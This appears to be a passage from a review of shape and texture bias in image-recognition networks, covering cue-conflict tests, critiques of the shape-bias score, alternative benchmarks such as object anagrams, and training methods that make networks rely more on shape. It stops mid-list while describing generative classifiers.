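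A test that offers only "shape" and "texture" as answers cannot distinguish local shape from global shape. Baker and colleagues then tested the two separately. When they disrupted an object's overall form but kept its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shape. When they made small changes along the contour, the networks failed on objects that people recognised easily. They concluded that CNNs use local shape, such as how neighbouring edges meet, but have no access to global shape.

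### Where the texture bias comes from

A CNN might favour texture because of its design or its training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested both explanations. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on conflicting images, with either the shape or the texture as the right answer. The fairest of these tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, since the "shape" and the "texture" then differ only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design did not prevent them from using shape.

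During ImageNet training, the network usually sees a randomly cropped part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop may cut off most of an object's outline but usually contains some of its texture. Hermann and colleagues found that cropping every photograph around its centre instead raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting colours and adding blur or noise during training also raised the share, and combining these changes raised it further. All figures in the table are percentages, and each row adds to the training changes in the row above.

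| Training of ResNet-50 | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| With crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| With more frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

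Changing the network's design affected shape bias much less. Replacing convolution with a form of attention barely changed the score (20.2% against 23.2%), and networks modelled on the primate visual system were no more shape-biased than others. SimCLR, which trains without labels, scored 37.0%, but a network trained with labels on the same altered photographs scored 40.4%, so training without labels mattered less than it seemed to.

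Hermann and colleagues also froze AlexNet after ordinary ImageNet training and fitted a simple classifier to the responses of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. AlexNet had plenty of information about shape at that layer and lost some of it in the final layers, which turn features into categories. A texture answer therefore shows which information had more influence in the final layers, and is poor evidence that the network has not detected the shape.

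Kayyam (2026) argues in a position paper that purely feed-forward (single-pass) CNNs are texture-biased because of their architecture, not their training, and that more data or altered photographs will not fix this. That is hard to reconcile with a single architecture moving from 19.5% to 62.2%. But even at 62.2%, the network named the shape in only 38.3% of the images, so Kayyam could still be right that such networks make poor use of an object's whole form.

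### What the score leaves out

Most studies summarise the test in one number, the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that name the shape category and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that name the texture category. Answers that name neither drop out. Take two imaginary networks tested on the 1,200 images:

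| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 300 | 500 | 400 | 0.375 |
| Network B | 60 | 5 | 1,135 | 0.92 |

Network B scores almost as high as people do, but it recognised the shape in only 5% of the images, compared with 25% for network A. B's score is high because it hardly ever recognised the texture. Replacing each of a network's texture answers with a random wrong answer would give it a perfect score without making it any better at recognising shapes.

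A real network can have a higher shape bias than another mainly because it gives fewer texture answers. Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had learned its features by predicting how far a photograph had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same test. It named the shape in 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the ordinary network's 13.5%, but it named the texture in only 29.8%, compared with 48.2%. The shape-bias formula would also make the VGG-19 tested by Baker and colleagues slightly shape-biased, at 5/9 or 0.56, even though it failed to name 35 of the 40 shapes.

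The remedy is to report the two counts as well as the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues did. Many later studies give only the ratio, and they do not all calculate it in the same way. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the per-category scores. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found with the original images that the balance between shape and texture answers varies strongly from object to object, so the choice of calculation can matter.

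### Vision-language models and prompts

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed cue-conflict images to a wide range of vision-language models and asked which of the sixteen listed categories best described each image. Among the models that followed the instructions, shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most scored higher than CLIP's roughly 60%, and all scored far above ResNet-50's 22%, but none came near the human 96%. Scores were similar when the models wrote a short caption instead. The models usually named one of the image's two categories (for 78.9% of images on average when answering the question), so their scores do not have the weakness of network B's.

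Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to change the answers by rewording the question. Asking for the texture changed them more than asking for the shape, which made little difference because the models mostly named the shape already. They also had a language model write new prompts repeatedly, telling it after each attempt how the score had changed. These methods moved the shape bias of one open model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two categories. The search used the test images, so the same prompts might have less effect on new ones.

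A range of 23 points is modest, but instructions don't fully control people's answers either. In the original study, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still named the shape in about 70% of the answers that matched one or the other.

The results suggest that the image encoder passes on information about both shape and texture, and that the language model picks one. In the models Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, a single answer option received nearly all the probability. In one of these models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely options in only 17.7% of cases. The researchers took this to mean that the language model in effect discards the other cue. But the pattern may just reflect training to answer with one letter, since a different prompt could bring the other cue back.

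Language seems to matter during training too. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), image networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape on a similar set of small images with conflicting shape and texture.

The models of 2024 are now several generations old, and newer work tests other conflicts. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 on images with competing objects in different positions, colours or spatial frequencies, or with text that names something other than the object shown. Each model differed substantially from people on at least one conflict. Model size made a consistent difference only when the conflict was with text, where the smallest Qwen3.5 model went by the object 29.4% of the time and a much larger one did so 96.5% of the time.

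Prompts worked very unevenly on these newer models. Qwen3.5-9B was always correct when told which of two positions to report (left or right, top or bottom). But in one of the conflicts between spatial frequencies, it could name one of the two cues only 0.2% of the time when asked for it, and InternVL3.5-8B could do so only 0.8% of the time. People hardly ever named that cue unprompted either (2.6%). Prompts can apparently shift a model between cues it already detects, but they do not help much with a cue it barely detects.

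### Objections to the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the way the original test was done.

The style transfer used to apply the "textures" also carries over colours and bits of contour. If the source is a picture of many chairs, a boat covered in "chair texture" contains recognisable pieces of chair, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to the shape of those pieces.

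The texture also fills the background. An airplane made of clocks sits in a sky made of clocks, so the clock texture covers far more of the image than the airplane does. CNNs combine evidence from the whole image, which tilts their answers towards the texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by blanking out the texture around the object. The shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, it rose about as much without any retraining as it does after retraining on repainted photographs. Doshi and colleagues prefer to measure shape directly, with a Configural Shape Score based on pairs of objects built from the same pieces in different arrangements.

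The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the sixteen objects. Someone unsure whether to call an image a cat or an elephant could match the outline in the image to the one on the icon. This is plausible, but no one knows how large the effect is. Burgert and colleagues used written names instead of icons, but their experiment had no cue-conflict images, so it can't show how people would have classified those images without the icons.

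All three objections suggest that the measured gap between 22% and 96% is too wide. The first two do not explain why the gap exists, because people and networks saw the same images, with the same stray contours and crowded backgrounds, and mostly gave opposite answers.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also argue that a cue conflict doesn't measure which cue an observer depends on in ordinary photographs, because the observer may go with whichever cue is more conspicuous in an odd image. They propose weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy drops.

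They took 50 photographs from each of sixteen categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

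Twenty people saw the images with the standard masked exposure. The table gives each observer's accuracy as a percentage of that observer's accuracy on the original photographs. The modern ResNet-50 has the same basic design as the standard one but was trained with a newer, more elaborate recipe.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
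| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Better training made CNNs much less dependent on local shape, and CLIP came closest to people.

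Comparing the columns is risky, though, because the alterations differ in strength. When Burgert and colleagues checked 800 ImageNet images, the filter had left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle had left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's performance by much more than 20%. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could lower performance for reasons unrelated to shape, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

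Comparing observers within a column is safer, since they all faced the same alteration. These comparisons partly support the original claim. The standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed, while people lost about 2%, so the network depended more on texture than people did.

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. ResNet-50 performed fairly well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones. It seems to have needed features of an intermediate size, such as a face or a wheel, but not to have needed them in the right places. Whether to call this "local shape" or "texture" is partly a matter of definition, but either way it differs from recognising an object by its overall form.

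People did well on the shuffled images too, keeping 76% of their accuracy when a photograph was scrambled into 36 pieces. This counts against the idea that human recognition depends only on global shape. The people tested by Baker and colleagues fell to 28% when the overall form was disrupted, but their images had no colour or texture. People seem to use whatever information an image contains, and to rely on overall form when there is little else.

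### Separate scores for shape and texture

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Shape was therefore easier for people to see than texture, which must account for some of the human preference for shape.

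Kim and colleagues also object to limiting a network's answers to the sixteen categories. If its top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the list, the test counts the answer as cat. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With only the sixteen allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Many of the answers used to calculate a shape-bias score are therefore not the network's top choice.

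REFINED-BIAS, a replacement for the cue-conflict test, shows one cue at a time. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry or cheetah, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

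The scoring uses the network's full ranking of the 1,000 categories. If the right category has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, the network's sensitivity to shape over $N$ shape images is:

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The correct shape label adds 1 to the shape sensitivity score if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Texture sensitivity is scored the same way. A network that is bad at recognizing both shape and texture now gets two low scores, whereas the old ratio could have made it look strongly shape-biased.

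Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49, or almost no preference, on Kim and colleagues' own images. The results of the two tests differed most for adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. It raised shape bias on the cue-conflict test more than methods meant to promote shape did, but it didn't increase sensitivity to either shape or texture on the new test. Adversarial training had apparently made the networks worse at using texture without making them better at using shape.

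The new test also clears up a contradiction in results from the old one. Among versions of ResNet-50, those with a higher shape bias on the old test tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs, but among networks of different designs, those with a higher shape bias tended to be more accurate. The new test scores sensitivity to shape and texture separately, and the more accurate ResNet-50 versions tended to score higher on both.

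REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues judge it partly by whether its results match the effects they expected from each training method, which assumes that those expectations were right. The figure of 0.49 also depends on the choice of categories, since it compares how well a network recognizes hourglasses by outline with how well it recognizes strawberries by surface. With less distinctive categories, the results became mixed. Because no image contains both cues, the test cannot show which one an observer would follow when the two conflict.

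Kim and colleagues give the original cue-conflict test credit. They point out that it used style transfer for a practical reason, because purer images such as sketches were too unlike photographs for the CNNs of the time. The test did reveal a real difference between people and those networks. Later work showed that this difference was smaller than the scores suggested, involved local shape as well as texture, and came largely from training.

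### Shape in three dimensions

Nearly all of these tests treat shape as flat. Real objects also show their form through shading, shadows and the contours inside their outline, which matter most from unusual angles. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used computer models to produce 120,000 images of objects seen from many angles and covered in the wrong texture. Some images had shading and shadows, and others showed only the outer contour.

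People were much better than any of the networks at naming the objects by shape. This supports the original finding without relying on style transfer. The gap was smaller when the images included shading and shadows, so tests with flat shapes overstate how much networks depend on texture.

Shading and shadows helped people mainly with objects seen from unusual angles, where the outline alone gives little information, but helped the networks most with typical views. The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. Alternatively, the training data may have included too few unusual views for the networks to recognise objects from those angles, however well they used the shading. Training the same networks on objects photographed from all sides would help distinguish the two explanations.

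## Training networks to rely on shape

Much of the texture preference in older CNNs came from their training, so different training should reduce it. Researchers have tried to increase networks' shape bias by altering the training images, using far more of them, and imitating the way infants' eyesight develops. They often expected accuracy on degraded images and agreement with human errors to rise as well. Shape bias and accuracy have often risen a good deal, but agreement with human errors has changed much less in the studies that measured it.

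### Repainted and redrawn photographs

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues introduced stylised training, which retrains a network on repainted photographs. This made ResNet-50 far more shape-biased and also more robust, and they concluded that the increase in shape bias had caused the increase in robustness.

But repainting also makes the training images much more varied in style, with one cat in thick brushstrokes and another in flat blocks of colour. This variety might produce robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations by using an edge detector to turn photographs into white lines on black. These edge maps keep an object's shape and remove its texture, but they all have the same style. If shape were the cause of robustness, training on edge maps should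 help at least as much as training on paintings.

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on 20 ImageNet categories. Networks that started on paintings or edge maps then trained on a mixture that included the ordinary photographs. In some versions, the researchers also randomly rescaled and shifted the filters' responses to those photographs. The average and spread of these responses carry much of an image's style, so changing them scrambles the style information inside the network.

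| Training | Shape answers to 400 cue-conflict images | Accuracy on shuffled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 63 | 67.2% |
| Paintings | 144 | 38.5% |
| Edge maps | 155 | 34.1% |
| Edge maps, with scrambled style | 193 | 28.4% |

The shuffled photographs were cut into 16 pieces, and every network had classified them correctly when they were whole, so a low score means that the network depended on the layout. By both measures, training on edge maps made the network rely on shape slightly more than training on paintings did. But only training on paintings made it much better at handling distortions such as noise and blur, while edge maps gave no consistent benefit.

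Mummadi and colleagues also found that robustness can rise while shape bias falls. Training on edge maps repainted in the style of paintings produced the highest shape bias. Blending these images half and half with the original photographs gave the best robustness, but it restored texture and sharply lowered shape bias. They conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Their network and training set were small, but a few clear cases in which shape bias and robustness do not rise together are enough to support the argument.

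CNNs often contain normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each filter's responses. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only these scaling and shifting numbers, leaving the filters unchanged. Retraining on stylised images considerably increased shape bias, and retraining on distorted images considerably increased robustness. The network must already have learned features that responded to shape during ordinary training, but gave them little weight. This fits what Hermann and colleagues found in AlexNet's later layers.

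These results don't show whether networks trained on stylised images make more human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that a ResNet-50 trained on such images failed on noticeably different sketches from an ordinary ResNet-50, but a network's errors can differ from those of other networks without being more like people's.

### Blurred training images

Networks are trained mostly on sharp photographs, but much of what people see is blurred. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and its lens takes a moment to refocus when the gaze shifts to something nearer or farther away. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, suspected that networks rely on fine detail because it is nearly always available in training. Blurring some of the training images should push a network to rely on coarser patterns, which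 carry more of an object's overall form.

They trained eight CNN designs in three ways: on clear images only, on mostly clear images with some blur, and on a strong-blur mixture. In the strong-blur mixture, each image had an equal chance of a blur 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide. The widest blur reduces the contrast of a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels to about 4% of its original level.

To see what had changed inside the networks, Jang and Tong showed them striped patterns of different fineness and recorded which ones each unit responded to most. Units in the blur-trained networks responded most to much coarser stripes than units in the standard networks did, and training on strong blur caused the largest shift. Mild blur also raised shape bias slightly but consistently across all sixteen categories, while strong blur raised it more and closed a considerable part of the gap between the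 networks and people. Blur training also made the networks better at recognizing images with most of the 19 distortions in a standard test, including several kinds of noise that they had not trained on.

Blur-trained networks also predicted brain activity better, most clearly in the early visual areas. In recordings from monkeys looking at clear pictures, strong blur training improved predictions for the first two stages of visual cortex but not for two later ones, which are more involved in recognising objects. In scans of people, predictions for later areas also showed some improvement.

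The errors changed much less. Wolff and colleagues report that these blur-trained networks had slightly higher error consistency with people than standard networks did, but it was still well below 0.2. Pairs of people average 0.43 on the same benchmark.

Training on blurred images also probably doesn't teach a network to use an object's whole form. Jang and Tong mapped which regions of a picture of a bottle covered in clock texture contributed most to VGG-19's answer. The standard version relied on scattered bits of clock, and the version trained with strong blur relied on the bottle cap. For a dog, the strong-blur version relied on the head. The cap and the head are better clues than texture, but they are still only parts of the objects. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) reports that a mixture of sharp and blurred images gave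 the most human-like tolerance of blur, but that every kind of blur training improved the recognition of global shape at most slightly. A network can switch from small patches of detail to larger, smoother patches without making much use of how they are arranged.

### Much larger networks and training sets

Making a network larger and training it on more images might favour shape, though only indirectly, since a texture that reliably predicts the label in one collection probably predicts it less reliably in a larger and more varied one. The best-known case is ViT-22B, a 2023 vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Wolff and colleagues list its scores on the model-vs-human benchmark beside those of people and of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP.

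| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

ViT-22B came close to people in shape bias and was more accurate than they were. But its errors were no more like people's than those of OpenCLIP, whose shape bias was 27 points lower. The two models' error consistency with people differed by 0.02, which is too little to mean anything. If a preference for shape were the main reason people make the errors they do, ViT-22B's errors should have been noticeably more like theirs than OpenCLIP's were.

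The gap in accuracy does not explain the low consistency either. Two observers with average accuracies of 0.72 and 0.80 could reach an error consistency of about 0.78, far above 0.26. The 0.78 figure is only a rough guide because the benchmark averages over many separate sets.

### A training schedule based on human eyesight

Newborns see a blurred and nearly colourless world. MIT's *Study: Babies' poor vision may help organize visual brain pathways* (2025) attributes this to immature cone cells in the retina, and describes a proposal that this early vision leads some brain cells to specialise in coarse patterns. Evidence from children born with cataracts hints that the early stage is useful. Even after surgery removes the cataracts, some of these children have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an object are arranged, perhaps because they missed the usual slow improvement in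 vision.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, based a training schedule on this development. They collected decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision. A program filters each training image to match what a person of a given age could see, and that age increases as training goes on.

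Acuity becomes blur. Eye tests express it as a fraction, so that someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 600. For an image $w$ pixels wide and an acuity of $x$, the width of the blur is:

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100 \times x}$$

In an image 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a blur about 9 pixels wide, and normal 20/20 vision gives one of about 0.3 pixels, which is barely visible.

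Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see faint patterns. The program splits the image into wave patterns of every fineness and direction, measures the power of each, and deletes those below a threshold. At age $t$, the threshold is based on:

$$P_{\max} \times \beta \times (1 - C_t)$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a newborn misses. If $\beta$ were 0.0001, a newborn would lose every pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest. Beyond a certain age, the program also divides the threshold by a number that grows with age.

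Colour is the simplest of the three. The program blends a greyscale copy of the image with the original, starting with pure grey and ending with full colour.

The filtering applies only during training. Lu and colleagues selected three versions of the schedule, in which each pass through the training images stands for one, two or four months of life. When each pass stands for fewer months, the network trains longer on poor images.

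#### Results

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0% on new photographs. The fastest training schedule raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle schedule raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The slowest produced a shape bias of 0.90, about the same as in children aged four to six. The middle schedule also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

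Further training runs showed which parts of the schedule mattered. Each figure below comes from a single network, so small differences may be chance.

| Abilities that developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

The contrast threshold contributed most to the networks' reliance on shape, which is surprising given how much earlier research concentrated on blur. Blur removes fine patterns, even strong ones, whereas the threshold removes any pattern that is weak, including coarse ones that blur would keep. Lu and colleagues found that strong coarse patterns mostly carry the structure of objects, while weak coarse patterns look more like texture. Blur keeps both, so a blurred image still contains a good deal of texture.

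They also tested whether the order matters by giving a network the same levels of filtering in random order. The network with the natural order gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers, especially later in training. The 2023 blur study found little benefit in going from blurred to sharp images, but it varied only blur, which on its own also did little in the experiments of Lu and colleagues.

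The network on the middle schedule lost accuracy under blur at about the same rate as people. When Lu and colleagues applied 16 other distortions at high strength, the network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate with defects such as heavy compression. The schedule included blur but no noise, so the noise results are more impressive than the blur results.

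The contrast filter raised shape bias and robustness together, so the experiments by Lu and colleagues do not establish their view that this robustness comes from relying on shape. The 2021 comparison of paintings with edge maps shows why a joint increase is not enough. A network trained on equally varied images, but with no increase in shape bias, would help test their view.

These results also do not show whether the network fails on the same images as people. Its accuracy could fall at the same rate as theirs as blur increases, even if it failed on quite different images at each level of blur.

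#### Hidden shapes

The schedule seems to do more than make networks ignore texture. Lu and colleagues tested it on the IllusionBench pictures, in which scenery forms the shape of an object.

| Network | Named the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, fastest schedule | 16.4% |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 17.1% |
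| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, slowest schedule | 36.2% |

The stylised network is among the most shape-biased on the cue-conflict test, yet it recognised few of these shapes. The fastest schedule doubled shape bias on ecoset, but the resulting network recognised the shapes no better than an ordinary vision transformer. Only the slowest schedule improved recognition much, and that network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, while people recognise nearly all of them. The general-purpose models in the table are several generations old.

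### Learning from infant-like video

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks without labels, which in that respect is closer to an infant's situation. Some networks learned from videos that circle an object, and others from about 35,000 frames from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The images began blurred and pale, and became sharp and colourful in five stages.

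Cai and colleagues also added a rule based on continuity. Neighbouring frames in a video usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so the training made the network's representations of those frames more similar. This favours features that don't change with the viewpoint. The continuity was rather rough in the circling videos, since the team used ten frames from each, about 36 degrees apart.

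Every version of this training made recognition more robust. The best version used the infant-like images for the first 30% of training and standard altered images afterwards, and applied the continuity rule throughout. It beat standard label-free training at recognizing clean and degraded images and at judging which of two things was closer.

Both studies show that starting with poor images can help, but their results differ on which limitations to copy. Lu and colleagues found that contrast sensitivity mattered most, yet Cai and colleagues left it out and still got a benefit. Continuity between video frames could account for some of that benefit, since Lu and colleagues trained on still photographs. The studies also differ in their data and training methods, so testing this explanation would take a direct comparison.

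### Using texture less or seeing shape better

A network's shape bias can rise merely because it has become worse at recognising textures, so Doshi and colleagues designed a test on which networks can score higher only by recognising shapes better. It uses object anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

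They made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the generator estimated the noise once for the picture as it stood, using a description of a wolf, and once for the picture with its pieces rearranged, using a description of an elephant. A program moved the second estimate's pieces back to their original places, added the two estimates and used the result to remove noise from the picture. The final pieces therefore had to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

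The test has 72 pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the network classifies both animals correctly. Random guessing gets one picture right with probability 1/9 and both with probability 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that uses only the pieces and not their arrangement would give both pictures in a pair the same answer, so it could get half of all the pictures right and still score zero.

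Doshi and colleagues used this test on networks altered in three ways known to raise shape bias: stylised training, adversarial training, and sparsity, which passes only the strongest responses in each layer to the next. All three raised shape bias substantially, and stronger adversarial training raised it further, but none raised the Configural Shape Score much. When they mapped what the stylised ResNet-50 relied on, they often found small, richly textured fragments rather than the whole object. These methods seem mostly to have weakened the networks' use of texture.

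Across all 86 networks, shape bias and anagram scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A network with a high shape bias is more likely than most to be good at anagrams. But shape bias does not closely predict any particular network's anagram score, even though Doshi and colleagues had adjusted shape bias for how accurately each network recognised shapes.

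Accuracy on ordinary photographs is no better a guide. Two vision transformers of the same size and design had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76% for one trained on labels and 75% for SigLIP, which learned from images and captions. On the 72 anagram pairs, the label-trained network scored 24% (17 pairs) and SigLIP scored 78% (56 pairs). Chance could easily produce a gap of a few points on this test, but not one this large.

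The highest scores came from transformers trained on images with captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, or on images without labels, such as DINOv2. Doshi and colleagues attribute these high scores to the training objectives. The amount of data could also matter, since these networks were typically trained on many more images than ImageNet contains.

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues for new architectures, and the anagram results support part of that argument. The best networks were all transformers, in which distant patches can exchange information directly, while a standard ResNet-50 scored only 17%. However, the label-trained transformer could combine distant patches in the same way as SigLIP but did so very little, so a suitable architecture is not enough on its own.

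### How a network combines the pieces

At each layer of a vision transformer, patches exchange information through attention, with every patch taking in a weighted mixture of information from the others. Doshi and colleagues could therefore block some of these exchanges to test how a network solves anagrams.

They used a version of DINOv2 that scored 61%. It divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. At a chosen layer, they let each patch receive information either only from patches within one or two steps or only from patches farther away. An extra slot called the class token, which gathers information for the final answer, could still receive information from everywhere.

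Letting DINOv2's patches exchange information only with close neighbours substantially changed the content of the class token and lowered the anagram score, especially when the limit applied to the middle layers. Blocking exchanges between close neighbours made little or no difference. The neighbourhood extended two patches in every direction and was about 70 pixels wide. An anagram piece is 64 pixels wide, so in effect DINOv2 needed information to travel between pieces. The label-trained transformer that scored 24% depended much less on long-range exchanges.

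The importance of the middle layers suggests that early layers describe each patch mostly by itself, middle layers revise these descriptions using the rest of the picture, and later layers collect the results. For example, the network might first describe a patch as a grey curve, then as part of an elephant's trunk once it has processed the ears and legs.

Another experiment supports this account and extends it to networks without attention. Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly a network represents two pictures at each layer. They compared pairs that shared only their pieces, pairs that shared only the animal, and pairs that shared neither. In the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP model, pictures with the same pieces were the most alike. Just past the middle, pictures of the same animal began to grow more alike, and by the end sharing pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, which has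 no attention, sharing pieces mattered most at every layer.

A network might still identify the animal from the seams alone, because rearranging the pieces creates new combinations where they meet. BagNets, which can only use patches of up to about 33 pixels, should be able to use such clues, but they got between one and four of the 72 pairs right. That rules out clues that fit within a patch of that size. A network that combined evidence over 100 pixels or so could still get some pairs right by recognising an ear next to an eye, without using the entire animal.

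### Does better shape recognition make networks more human?

The Configural Shape Score predicts other abilities better than shape bias does. Across the 86 networks, it correlated at 0.81 with accuracy under noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. It correlated at 0.76 with a tendency to rely on the object rather than the background, compared with 0.32. Combining parts into a whole may make recognition robust, or large, well-trained networks may simply be better at everything. A correlation across existing networks cannot distinguish between these explanations. To do so, an experiment like the one with edge maps would have to change configural skill without changing the networks' other abilities.

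Doshi and colleagues also tested people on the anagrams, showing each picture for 750 milliseconds before a mask appeared. The best networks came close to the human score. However, a study led by Biyu He of New York University found that more than 200 networks were consistently worse than people at recognising objects when only the overall shape was available (reported in Voss, 2026, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*).

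That is hard to reconcile with the near-human anagram scores, and with the 2026 comparison in which 34 of 45 models recognised silhouettes better than people did. But the tests give networks different information. An anagram still has painted surfaces, and its pieces may contain an eye or a paw, so a network can combine recognisable parts, which a distorted silhouette lacks. Networks may have become good at identifying an object from the arrangement of its parts while remaining worse than people at recognising it from a damaged outline alone.

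## Blurring the image before the network sees it

Training on repainted or blurred photographs changes the network, but part of the disagreement between people and networks may arise because they receive different information from the same image. The lens of the eye spreads light slightly, the retina has a limited number of light-sensitive cells, and early neural processing weakens fine patterns further. People lose the most detail in brief exposures, such as the standard 200 milliseconds, while a network receives every pixel at full sharpness.

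Networks can use detail that means nothing to people. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) describes experiments in which networks accurately classified photographs that had been stripped of their coarse patterns and look mostly like noise to a person. If a network uses such detail and a person never receives it, the two will make different mistakes even if they would treat the same information in the same way.

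### An image generator used as a classifier

The evidence for this idea began with a result that seemed to point elsewhere. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three programs that generate pictures from text: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. Such a program does not name objects, but it can serve as a classifier. With Imagen, the method works like this:

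1. Add random noise to the test image.
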